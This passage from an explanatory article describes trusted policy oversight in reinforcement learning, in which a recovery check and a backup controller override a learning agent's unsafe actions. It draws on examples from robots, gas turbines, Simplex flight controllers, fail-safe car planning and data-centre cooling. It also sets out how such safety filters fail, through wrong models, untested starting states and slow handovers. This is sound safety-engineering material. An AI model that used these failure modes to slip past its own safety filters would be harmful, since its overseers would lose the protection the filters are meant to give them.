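# Trusted policy oversight: limiting exploration to actions a trusted policy can recover from

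## The proposal and the parts it needs

Trusted policy oversight is a method for preventing a machine-learning system from causing irreversible harm while it learns by trial and error. The system may try an unfamiliar action only if a second controller, which its designers already trust, could restore safety afterwards. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named the method and described it in two sentences in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Engineers had built something similar some years earlier, and versions of the method now run on real robots.

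### Learning by trial and error

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns what to do from the consequences of its actions. For example, a wheeled robot on a raised platform is at any moment in some *state*, which here is its distance from the edge and its speed. It takes an *action*, such as speeding up, holding its speed or braking. The action leads to a new state and to a *reward*, a number that the designers use to score the robot's performance, such as a point for every parcel delivered. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward over the long run, which can mean giving up reward now to reach better states later. The policy being trained is called the *learner*.

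Nobody tells the learner which action is right, and it sees results only for the actions it tries. If it always repeats the best action it has found so far, it may never find a better one. So it has to *explore*, which means taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn what they do. The crudest method, epsilon-greedy, picks an action at random on a small share of steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes two others. Boltzmann exploration gives promising actions a higher probability, and an exploration bonus adds extra reward for actions the learner has rarely tried in a given state.

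None of these recipes accounts for damage. A robot that decides once a second and acts at random one time in a hundred makes about 36 random moves an hour, and it may make one of them at the edge of the platform. In an Atari game this hardly matters, because the worst outcome is a lost life or a lower score. Outside a game, as Amodei and colleagues point out, a bad exploratory action can destroy the system or trap it in a state with no way out. They add that cleverer exploration could do more harm than random moves, because the agent may consistently follow a bad plan for a long time.

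An environment is *ergodic* if some policy leads from any state to any other, so that every mistake can eventually be corrected. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most exploration algorithms rely on ergodicity for their performance guarantees, and that most physical systems are not ergodic. Their example is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

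### Two sentences in a list of six

Practical projects in 2016 often hard-coded ways to avoid the danger. A helicopter's software, for example, might override the learner and climb whenever the helicopter came too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues thought this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. They doubted it would work for a system running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, and listed six more general approaches.

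Trusted policy oversight is the fifth approach to safe exploration listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper proposes that, given a trusted policy and a model of the environment, we can "limit exploration to actions ...". A dive towards the ground is fine as long as "we know we can pull out of the dive in time". That is the whole entry, and it includes no algorithm, experiment or citation.

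The entry mentions two of the parts the proposal needs but defines neither. The *trusted policy* is the separate policy relied on to restore safety, which other papers call the backup, recovery, fallback or safe prior policy. The entry does not specify what would justify trusting it. The *environment model* can be anything that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.

The scheme needs two more parts. The *recovery check* uses the model to determine, before the robot carries out each proposed action, whether the trusted policy could recover from the result. If it could not, an *override* replaces the learner's action with the trusted policy's. The replacement is necessary because a helicopter in mid-air, for example, cannot simply decline to act. Papers also call an override an intervention, and the whole mechanism a shield or safety filter.

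Designers must also define "recover" by specifying the *failure states*, which the system must never reach, and the *resting set*, the safe states in which the trusted policy can stay indefinitely. They don't have to list every way the system could reach a failure state.

Control engineers have since settled on much the same set of parts. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define a safety filter as a fallback policy, a monitor that checks whether a proposed action preserves safety, and an intervention scheme that overrides the action when it does not. Most of the methods they cover also rely on a model of the system's dynamics. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) applies the same three-part design to a policy that is still learning.

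### Braking before an edge

Suppose the robot is 10 m from the edge of the platform, moving straight towards it at 4 m/s, and chooses an action once a second. The failure state is going over the edge. The trusted policy brakes at 2 m/s² until the robot stops, and the resting set is standing still anywhere on the platform. The environment model uses the standard equations for constant acceleration. In one second at starting speed v and acceleration a, the robot covers v + a/2 metres, and from speed v the trusted policy needs v²/(2 × 2) metres to stop.

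For each action the learner might propose, the recovery check calculates where the robot would be one second later and compares the distance left with the distance the trusted policy would then need to recover.

| Proposed action for the next second | Distance left | Speed then | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 7 m | 2 m/s | 1 m | allow |
| Hold speed | 6 m | 4 m/s | 4 m | allow |
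| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 5 m | 6 m/s | 9 m | refuse |

Holding speed passes the check with 2 m to spare. Accelerating fails. It would leave the robot 5 m from the edge after one second, but even with the hardest braking available from there, the robot would reach the edge one second later, still moving at 4 m/s. The check therefore has to refuse the action while the robot can still brake in time.

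Suppose the learner holds its speed and then proposes to hold it again. That would leave 2 m, but the robot needs 4 m to stop, so the check rejects the action and the trusted policy brakes. The robot stops 2 m from the edge. Until the braking starts, the learner drives toward the edge at full speed and learns whatever it can from doing so, which is the reason for allowing the approach.

A hard-coded rule that looks only at distance, such as "brake within 4 m of the edge", would not fire after the bad acceleration, because the robot is still 5 m away. *The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019) uses roughly this kind of rule to protect a robot on a table. When the robot gets too close to the edge, a backup policy turns it until it no longer faces the edge. This method has a trusted policy and an override, but it uses a fixed trigger instead of a prediction. That can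 work well for a robot that turns on the spot. If the robot has momentum, the trigger must also depend on speed, and working out how requires a model.

### The neighbouring entries

In the 2016 list, trusted policy oversight comes between *bounded exploration* and *human oversight*. The three have different requirements, though they can look like the same idea in different words.

Bounded exploration requires a region of states known to be safe, where even the worst available action leads to a recoverable state or limited harm. Inside that region the learner can explore freely. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a quadcopter flying high enough that a human or another policy would have ample time to rescue it. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice pilot who instead keeps a model helicopter low enough that switching it off still lands it safely. The safe altitude depends on the type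 of rescue available, so bounded exploration also presupposes a rescuer, though it does not consult one about each action.

Bounded exploration gives the agent a smaller space to learn in. If the platform robot can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², then 10 m from the edge it would have to be moving at no more than about 2.9 m/s for *every* action to be recoverable. Bounded exploration would therefore keep it out of the 4 m/s state altogether, whereas trusted policy oversight allows that state and withholds one action. The distinction is not sharp, though, because bounded exploration can also check individual actions. According to the 2016 text, an agent with a model can extrapolate forward to check whether an action would leave the safe region. The region can also grow as the agent gathers evidence. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) has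 a rover explore an unknown map cautiously outward from points known to be safe at the start.

Human oversight replaces the recovery check with a person, who reviews potentially unsafe actions before the learner takes them. In principle, it needs no environment model and no automatic trusted policy. Amodei and colleagues point out that there may be too many exploratory actions for people to check, or that the actions may come too fast for people to judge. The learner must therefore be good at telling which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. The platform robot would travel 12 m in the three seconds a supervisor might take to think, but it has only 10 m of room, so a trusted policy has to brake in the meantime. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, add that designers often automate a task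 so that nobody has to watch it.

Human supervisors can also fail to pay attention. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, count gathering driving data on public roads as exploration and examine two fatal crashes. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a phone had distracted the operator of an Uber test car throughout the trip, and managers rarely reviewed operators' behaviour, although they could have. Near Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla driver could have overridden the autopilot but did not. The Tesla's automatic emergency braking did not activate either, because the system did not recognise that a crash was coming. An automatic trusted policy would fail in the same way if its check could not detect the danger.

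### The gas turbine of 2008

A group at Siemens built most of the scheme eight years before the two sentences appeared. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) wanted to let a learner improve the control of industrial plants without seriously damaging them. They proposed a *safety function*, which estimates how safe an action is before the learner executes it, and a *backup policy*, which leads the plant from a critical state back to a safe one. The safety function corresponds to the recovery check, and the backup policy to the trusted policy.

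They classified states by the risk of a *fatal* transition, which represents damage and is defined as one whose reward falls below a set threshold. A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from there. It is *critical* if it is not supercritical but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are *safe*. The platform robot at 10 m and 4 m/s is in a critical state, and accelerating would put it in a supercritical one.

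Hans and colleagues used a small simulation of a gas turbine as their test case. More fuel gives more power, but too much sets off a humming that can damage the machine. Each step multiplies the humming by twice the fuel level, which runs from 0 to 1, so the humming grows whenever fuel is above 0.5. The controller can cut fuel by only 0.05 a step. With fuel at 0.9 and humming at 5, the simulation's equations give a reward of about 2.3, far above the damage threshold of −1. Even if the controller cuts fuel on each of the next two steps, the reward drops to about −4.7 on the second, and the other choices of action do no better. The test is difficult by design because in many states with an acceptable current reward, damage can no longer be avoided.

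The safety function estimated the lowest reward that would follow if the learner took an action and then handed over to the backup policy. It learned these estimates from data collected during exploration, so this version has no separate environment model. The learner worked outward in levels from its starting state, trying the actions that the safety function rated safe at one level before moving to the next.

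Hans and colleagues ran two experiments, and neither produced a fatal transition. In the first, the backup policy was a simple fixed rule (add fuel at or below 0.4, cut it otherwise), representing the cautious controller that many plants already have. In the second, they learned a backup policy from 324 recorded transitions made by a teacher. The second learner explored a smaller area, which they attribute to the short recording, because a weaker backup policy makes the safety function reject actions earlier than necessary. The second experiment also used a different way of planning paths through the states, so the backup policy may not be the only cause of the difference. The data from both runs were still enough to train policies with average rewards between 1.13 and 1.17, where the best possible was 1.166.

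That is a good result on a deterministic toy problem with two variables. Hans and colleagues left open how to handle many more variables and how to estimate the safety function's error.

### What the trusted policy "believes"

The second of those open questions also applies to the 2016 wording. Its first sentence limits exploration to actions the trusted policy *believes* we can recover from, and its second refers to what we *know*. Both differ from what the trusted policy can actually do, and belief is the weakest of the three. Strictly, a policy only maps states to actions, so any belief about recovery must come from the environment model and the recovery check. That belief can be wrong even when the policy works as designed.

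Moldovan and Abbeel made this complaint about the 2008 method, which they say judges safety from a best estimate and ignores how uncertain that estimate is. They also describe a subtler problem, which can arise when an explorer considers two maps equally likely. Both maps show a way home from a certain spot, but it starts in a different direction on each. The explorer can be certain that a way back exists and still have no policy that reliably finds it.

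One answer is to make the belief pessimistic. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) keep a set of environment models that fit the data so far. Before each action, their method adds the cost already incurred to a cautious estimate of the cost still to come if the learner takes the action and the trusted policy then takes over. The estimate rises where the models are uncertain. If the total stays under a fixed budget, the learner acts; otherwise the trusted policy does. This rule contains all four parts. They ran the method in simulation and on real hardware. They assume, among other things, that the trusted policy is safe and that the set of models contains the true one. Under these assumptions, they prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget throughout learning, which is a weaker guarantee than never reaching a failure state.

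Safety depends less on how good the trusted policy is than on how accurately the check predicts what that policy can do. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) makes this point about safety filters in general: any fallback policy will do if the monitor correctly predicts whether it will succeed, and a weak one only makes the filter intervene more often. For example, on a wet floor the platform robot might brake at only 1 m/s² and need 8 m to stop from 4 m/s. A check that uses the right braking figure prevents the robot from holding its speed, since that would leave only 6 m, so the robot brakes early and stays on the platform. If the check still assumes 2 m/s², it lets the robot continue, and the robot can no longer stop in time.

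## Choosing and testing the trusted policy

To restore safety, the trusted policy needs a resting set of states where it can stay indefinitely, and a known range of states from which it reaches that set without entering a failure state. The recovery check works only for states whose outcome somebody has calculated or measured.

The policy must also act quickly and with enough force. If the platform robot's brakes engaged two seconds late at 4 m/s, the robot would travel 8 of its 10 metres before it began to slow, leaving 2 m when it needs 4 m to stop. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) criticises existing methods for designing backup controllers because they set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

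The learner's training must not be able to change the trusted policy. If the two share parts of a neural network, an update that leads the learner to take more risks may also change how the trusted policy brakes, and earlier tests of its braking would no longer be valid.

### Why switching off often fails

Switching off often has no resting set, so it can be a poor trusted policy even though it is simple, fast and independent of the learner. An aircraft without engine power cannot hold its height. A walking robot in mid-stride stays up only because its next foot is about to land, so it falls if its motors lose power and may also fall if its joints freeze.

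Software can have the same problem. Suppose a program moves money between two accounts by debiting one and then crediting the other. If it stops between the two steps, the money is in neither account. The program has to finish the transfer or reverse it, and both require further actions.

A stationary car is safe in some places, but not in a motorway lane. *A Fail-safe Architecture for Automated Driving* argues that cars with more automation need *fail-operational* systems, which keep working after a fault, because these cars cannot rely on a back-up driver. Switching off can still work where designers restrict the starting states, as with the novice's model helicopter, which stays low enough to land safely without power.

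### Where trusted policies come from

Engineered controllers are the easiest to trust. Examples are a brake, a hover mode, and a linear controller, which multiplies each deviation from a balanced state by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some are even simpler. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, whose backup is a predefined roll and pull. Engineers can analyse such a controller mathematically, but it may work only in a narrow range of states. For example, a linear controller that balances a pole may work only when the pole is near upright, where the controller's simplified equations hold.

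Designers can instead train a policy only to recover, rewarding it for reaching the resting set but not for doing the task. Such a policy may learn to recover from states for which nobody has written a controller, such as a robot lying on its back. But engineers usually cannot tell from the network's weights which states the policy can recover from.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the backup is safe. In one case study, neural network controllers provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although they occasionally issued unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes the general approach, in which the system predicts where the backup would lead and can return at any time to the most recent trajectory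 it found safe.

A third source is past operation. Hans and colleagues learned one of their gas-turbine backup policies from a teacher's recorded transitions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) describes Gnu-RL, a controller that first learns from historical data to imitate the existing conventional feedback controller. Imitation captures cautious habits that nobody has written down as rules. But if a careful operator never lets the plant get near an unsafe state, the data contain no examples of recovering from one, so the imitated policy may be weakest at recovery, which is what the learner most needs it for.

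Human operators can improvise and may know things that no sensor measures, but they are slow and their attention lapses, as the Uber crash in Tempe showed. They therefore suit processes that give several minutes' warning. For anything faster, an engineered controller is the first choice if one covers the states the learner will reach. A learned policy needs stronger evidence before it can serve as the trusted policy.

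### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to run complex control software that they could not verify. A decision module switches to a simple, verified controller when the complex one approaches an unsafe region. The computer scientist Lui Sha explains the principle in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two sorting programs, a slow one that is proven correct and a fast one that is not.

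The system runs the fast program first and lets it rearrange items but not add, delete or change any. It then checks in one pass that the list is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

A flight controller's command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's solution is to check the state it would lead to. The system may execute a doubtful command if that state would still lie within the stability margin, and it must reject any command that might lead to instability. This is the recovery check from the platform example, and Sha's group was using it long before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was published.

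For a linear safety controller, the known range can be an ellipsoid. Let x be the list of deviations from the balanced state. Designers look for a matrix P such that V(x) = xᵀPx, a kind of squared distance from balance, always shrinks while the safety controller is running. They then choose a limit c so that no state with V(x) ≤ c breaks a safety rule or requires more force than the motors can produce. The safety controller keeps the system inside this ellipsoid once it is there, so the ellipsoid is also a resting set.

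*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes two ways to use such a controller. In the first, any unverified controller may run as long as the state stays inside the ellipsoid. In the second, the decision module computes what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more control interval and the safety controller ran from then on.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The 777 should therefore fly only where the secondary controller could keep it stable. Trust in the older laws comes largely from their long record, which covers the conditions in which 747s flew.

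Sha asks designers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. The timing condition is easy to overlook when both controllers share a computer. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which uses Simplex to back up deep-learning controllers for a pendulum and a small rover, reserves memory bandwidth and divides the processor's cache to reduce interference between the complex and simple software.

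*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The safety controller and decision module must also run in every control cycle. Later versions loosen some of these limits. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) uses a more robust backup controller that can also handle a class of physical failures. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) uses a *barrier certificate*, a function that proves the system cannot cross into an unsafe region, to verify the backup and automatically derive the switching rule.

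Better analysis can also enlarge the range of states in which the complex controller may run. *Real Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* combines calculations made before and during operation. On an inverted pendulum, this more than doubled the region from which engineers could verify recovery. A larger region gives a learner more room to explore without any loss of safety.

Recent work also lets the two controllers cooperate. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), an earlier design, Neural Simplex, passes limited information from the safe controller to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks, and *Synergistic Simplex* extends this cooperation to perception. Passing information to the complex controller does not in itself weaken the safe one, but any influence in the other direction would need its own check, because a faulty complex controller could mislead the safe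 controller meant to rescue the system from it.

### Fail-safe trajectories for cars

No single manoeuvre is always safe for a car in traffic, so its trusted policy has to be a plan that is updated as the car drives. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Magdici and Althoff) keeps an emergency manoeuvre ready at all times that would bring the car to a safe stop. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff) adds the requirement that the manoeuvre end in an *invariably safe* set, which contains only states from which the car can avoid collisions forever.

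The gap a car needs behind another car comes from the same braking calculation as for the platform robot. Suppose the test car drives at speed v, brakes at a and takes δ seconds to react, while the car ahead drives at w and can brake at b, which is at least as hard as a. The gap must then be at least v²/2a − w²/2b + vδ. The experiments use 4 m/s² for the test car, 5 m/s² for other cars and a reaction time of 0.3 s, so two cars travelling at 12.5 m/s need a gap of about 7.7 m. For a stationary obstacle, w is zero and the gap rises to about 23 m. The car can also use a second set of safe states, from which it avoids a collision by swerving into the next lane.

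In each planning cycle, the main planner proposes a trajectory based on what other road users will probably do. The safety layer predicts everything other road users could legally do and finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car can still escape. It attaches a fail-safe trajectory at that point, and the car may drive only the combined plan.

The proof that this works is by induction. The car starts at a standstill in a safe place. If the layer verifies a new plan, the car follows it. Otherwise, it continues with its previous verified plan, which already ends in safety. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, store that last plan in redundant memory, so it remains available if the computer that produces new ones fails. They also argue that developers can change the main planner without certifying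 it again, because the safety layer checks every plan it proposes.

A learner needs this from a trusted policy, and Pek and Althoff tested it directly. They wrote a deliberately bad planner that aimed for random speeds and weaved from side to side. When it accelerated a BMW to about 10 m/s towards a foam car, the fail-safe trajectory stopped the BMW directly in front of the foam car. In other tests the BMW swerved around a simulated car that cut in and braked, and around a foam pedestrian. The BMW remained safe in all 127 drives.

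Those drives used simple scenes, so Pek and Althoff also ran the safety layer on recordings of human driving in dense traffic near Munich. On the worst of four drives, 101 of 6,157 checks would have triggered the fail-safe trajectory. They judged 47 of these justified, most often because the driver was following too closely. The other 54 were unnecessary, 33 of them because the prediction did not include right-of-way rules. In 14 cases the situation was safe but the software failed to find a fail-safe trajectory, so the car would have needed its stored plan.

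The guarantee covers only collisions that the car would cause. It assumes that other road users obey traffic rules and that the sensors detect obstacles as soon as they come into view. In a later extension, *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every driving behaviour supplies a fail-safe trajectory along with its normal one, and fallback layers can use the fail-safe trajectory if the normal plan fails or is too risky.

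### Data-centre cooling and the return to rules

Google's data centres already had a working cooling controller when DeepMind, Google's AI company, built a learned one. At first the learned system made recommendations, which managers could accept or ignore, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly.

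Every five minutes the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and discards those it has little confidence in. It then chooses a remaining action that should save energy within the safety constraints. The local control system checks the instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out.

The trusted policy is the set of on-site rules and heuristics that the industry already used. Operators can return to it at any time. The system also switches automatically to a "neutral state" if the AI violates the safety constraints, and it transfers control gradually to avoid sudden changes. The resting set here is normal cooling. Turning the equipment off would be a failure because the servers would keep producing heat.

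This automatic switch reacts to a violation after it happens, and Gamble and Gao describe no recovery check before each action. A reactive switch may be good enough in a building that heats up slowly, but it would not save the platform robot. Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of around 30%, with the AI deliberately confined to a narrower operating range than it could have used. They don't report how often the system fell back to the rules or how well the fallbacks worked.

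Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a similar system at two commercial sites, one of them a university, in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They modified each building's management system so that it could switch safely between its usual rules and the learner. The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site, and energy use was 9% lower under the learner at one site and 13% lower at the other. The daily switching also tested the handover regularly, though at planned times and not in emergencies.

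The learner had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. Luo and colleagues found that the rule-based controller sometimes broke the sensor constraints too, in some cases because the researchers had set the limits too tightly. Switching back to the rule-based controller therefore did not guarantee that every reading would return to its permitted range. Designers should test an existing controller against the same limits as the learner before relying on it as the trusted policy.

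*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports savings of 14–21% in a production data centre from a cooling policy trained on recorded data. It also cites a 17.9% cost reduction at Google from model-predictive control, which plans ahead with an explicit model and replans at each step. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), that controller learned a linear model of the data centre through random exploration within safe limits.

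### Testing before learning starts

Designers need to define success before they test the trusted policy. A trial succeeds if the policy reaches the resting set within a stated time, stays there, and never enters a failure state. The hard part is choosing where each trial should start.

The states engineers designed the trusted policy for are usually the wrong ones to test it from, because the learner hands over when recovery is about to become impossible, leaving the policy little margin. Suppose engineers test the platform robot's brakes on a wet floor, where it can slow at only 1 m/s², and start each trial 6 m from the edge at 2 m/s. The robot needs 2 m to stop, so it passes every time. But in the earlier example, the learner hands over 6 m from the edge at 4 m/s, so the robot needs 8 m to stop and goes over the edge.

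Engineers can find realistic starting states by running the learner in simulation, including early and badly trained versions, and recording the states in which the override would fire. A deliberately reckless planner like Pek and Althoff's helps find states that an ordinary learner would rarely reach. Each trial starts from one of the recorded states, with variations in friction, sensor noise and delay. The trusted policy should run alongside the learner's software on the computer it will use in practice, because a delay in taking over is also a failure.

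The number of trials needed depends on the failure rate the designers want to claim. If the policy fails with probability p and the trials are independent, it passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the designers need enough trials that a policy with exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. This requires 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 2,995. At this confidence level, dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a close estimate, in this case 3,000.

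Any failures during the test raise the number:

| Claimed failure rate | Trials if none fail | Trials if one fails | Trials if two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

By this measure, 127 safe drives support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 43, even if every drive counts as an independent trial of the same task. Pek and Althoff's case for safety therefore rests mainly on their proof, while the drives show that a real car can follow the planned trajectories. Pek and colleagues cite an estimate that showing a self-driving car to be safer than human drivers would take 440 million km of testing, again at 95% confidence, and that developers would have to repeat the testing after each major software change. A trusted policy likewise needs retesting after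 a change.

A rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too high. If the learner triggers 1,000 overrides during training, a trusted policy with that rate has a 63% chance of failing at least once. To keep the chance below 5%, the policy must fail less than about once in 19,500 overrides, and supporting that claim takes about 58,000 trials without a failure. Simulation can supply that many, but the result depends on how accurate the simulator is. At two minutes each, trials on real hardware would take about 80 days of continuous running. Where failure is irreversible, it is therefore worth looking for a policy simple enough to prove safe, and using trials to test the assumptions behind the proof.

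The resting set needs a separate test because a policy can reach it and later drift out. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois slides based on Sha's, gives the usual formula for the probability of running for a time t without failure as e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. By the same shortcut, about 3,000 hours without a failure support a rate below one in 1,000 hours. This does not establish that the policy can stay in the resting set indefinitely, which requires a proof or a state that is stable by itself, such as a parked robot.

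All these figures apply only to the mix of starting states in the test. Suppose all 3,000 trials succeed, but only 30 of them start at high speed. Those 30 successes rule out a failure rate of 10% for high-speed starts, but not one of 9%. If the learner later starts exploring riskier actions and half of its overrides begin at high speed, the trusted policy could fail in more than 4% of all overrides, even though it passed every trial. Engineers therefore have to keep recording where overrides begin during training. The recovery check should treat any state outside the tested range as unrecoverable until new trials cover it.

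## Building the environment model and bounding its error

The recovery check must predict the result of an action the learner has not yet taken. Sensors measure only the present state, and applying records of earlier actions to that state requires a rule, which is already a model. The prediction must also cover everything the trusted policy would do afterward on its way to the resting set. Some methods, such as Hans and colleagues' safety function, learn to estimate the outcome directly, without predicting the intermediate states.

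In the wet-floor example, the check overestimated the brakes and the robot could not stop in time. A smaller error can also send it over the edge. If the brakes slow the robot at 1.2 m/s² instead of the assumed 2 m/s², it needs 4²/(2 × 1.2), or about 6.7 m, to stop from 4 m/s. After holding its speed, it has 6 m left and goes over the edge at 1.3 m/s. It would have stopped in time if it had braked immediately. A useful model therefore needs to give a bound on its error as well as a prediction.

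### Kinds of model and their error bounds

The simplest error bound is an assumed limit on the effects that known equations leave out. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, model a quadrotor's vertical acceleration as a constant times the motor thrust, plus gravity, a fixed correction and an unknown *disturbance*. They first assume that the disturbance never exceeds 1.5 m/s² in either direction. They then analyze safety as if the disturbance always took the worst value in that range, so the guarantee holds wherever the true disturbance stays within it.

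Widening the error bound makes it more likely to cover the real system but leaves the learner fewer actions to try. If the platform robot's designers assume braking of 2 ± 0.5 m/s², the worst case is 1.5 m/s² and a stopping distance of 5.3 m, so the check allows the robot to hold its speed. A bound of ± 0.8 m/s² would cover brakes that give only 1.2 m/s², which the narrower bound does not, but the check would then block holding speed.

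A physics simulator can represent collisions, gears and flexible parts that would be hard to capture in a short equation, but it does not come with an error bound. To estimate one, engineers have to run the same actions in the simulator and on the machine and record the largest difference, which covers only the conditions they tried. Fisac and colleagues warn that small changes between training and testing conditions can disrupt neural network policies, and that such changes are inevitable between a simulator and a real system. A trusted policy trained in simulation has the same weakness.

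A *Gaussian process* fits a smooth function to measurements and gives, at every point, a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures the uncertainty of that estimate. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. The *kernel*, a formula the designers choose, sets how strongly a measurement at one point affects the estimate at another, and therefore how fast the standard deviation grows.

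*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) starts from rough physics equations and uses a Gaussian process to learn only the remaining error. It relies on a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error lies within βσ of the estimate at every state and action simultaneously, where σ is the Gaussian process's standard deviation at that state and action. The multiplier is β = B + 4λ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)), where B limits how irregular the true error can be, λ describes the measurement noise, and γ is the most information that the measurements could carry about the error.

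The theorem depends on B, which designers have to assume. A patch of ice that abruptly changes a robot's braking could violate the assumption. The theoretical β can also be very conservative, so Koller and colleagues set it to 2 in their experiments. Under a normal distribution, an interval of two standard deviations on either side of the prediction contains the true value at a single point about 95% of the time, which is a much weaker guarantee than containing it at every point at once.

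Neural networks can learn from camera images, where a Gaussian process would struggle. To estimate their uncertainty, designers often train an *ensemble* of several networks with different random starting weights and measure how much their predictions disagree. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. Disagreement can signal error but doesn't bound it, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

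### Testing recovery against every plausible model

Designers can turn any of these error estimates into a set of plausible models. The set is *calibrated* at, say, 95% if the procedure that builds it includes the true system at least 95% of the time. The check should approve an action only if the trusted policy would recover under every model in the set. Then, if the set contains the true system, the trusted policy will recover even if no one knows which model is right.

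Suppose measurements of the platform robot's brakes are consistent with any deceleration from 1.2 to 2 m/s². At the middle value, 1.6 m/s², the robot stops in 5 m, so holding speed passes a check based on the best estimate. It would also pass a majority vote across the range, since any value above 1.33 m/s² is enough and five-sixths of the range lies above that. It fails only when the check requires every value in the range to be safe. The same trusted policy must also work under every model, for the reason given in Moldovan and Abbeel's example of the explorer with two maps.

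Such a check can easily become too cautious. *CoCoNav* (2026) warns that large uncertainty sets can leave a planner with no permissible plan. Its robot, which moves through crowds, updates its error bounds as it drives, tests a normal plan and a contingency plan against them, and brakes if neither passes.

Calibration also cannot help with a danger that no model in the set represents, a point *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes about missing variables and wrong model structure. For example, if the models differ only in brake strength, none of them includes a second robot that bumps into the first, however well calibrated the range of brake strengths is.

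### How errors grow with each step

Small errors accumulate when the check predicts many steps ahead. Let d be the largest error the model can make in one step, and let L be the most by which one step can multiply the gap between two nearby states. If the prediction is already off by e, after another step it is off by at most Le + d. Starting from a known state, the bound is d after one step, d(1 + L) after two and d(1 + L + L²) after three. After k steps it is

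d(L^k − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply kd when L is 1. With d = 0.01, the bound grows as follows:

| Steps ahead | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.87 |

With L = 1.2, doubling the number of steps from 10 to 20 makes the bound seven times larger. If the model's error d is 1 cm per step, the bound after 20 steps is 1.87 m, almost all of the 2 m that the platform robot has to spare after it holds its speed. Halving d with a better model allows fewer than four extra steps before the bound again reaches 1.87 m.

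Reducing L helps much more, and L depends partly on the trusted policy. Koller and colleagues note that predictions for a fixed sequence of actions can quickly become too uncertain to use, because the sequence does not correct deviations. A policy that steers back towards its planned path shrinks them. The best trusted policy for the recovery check corrects its own errors and reaches the resting set in few steps.

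### Predicting regions instead of points

Koller and colleagues include the growing error in the prediction itself. Their algorithm, SafeMPC, predicts an ellipsoid that should contain the next state. It passes the current ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the physics equations, then enlarges the result to cover the Gaussian process's uncertainty and the approximation error. Repeating this gives a sequence of ellipsoids that contains the system's whole path with probability at least 1 − δ.

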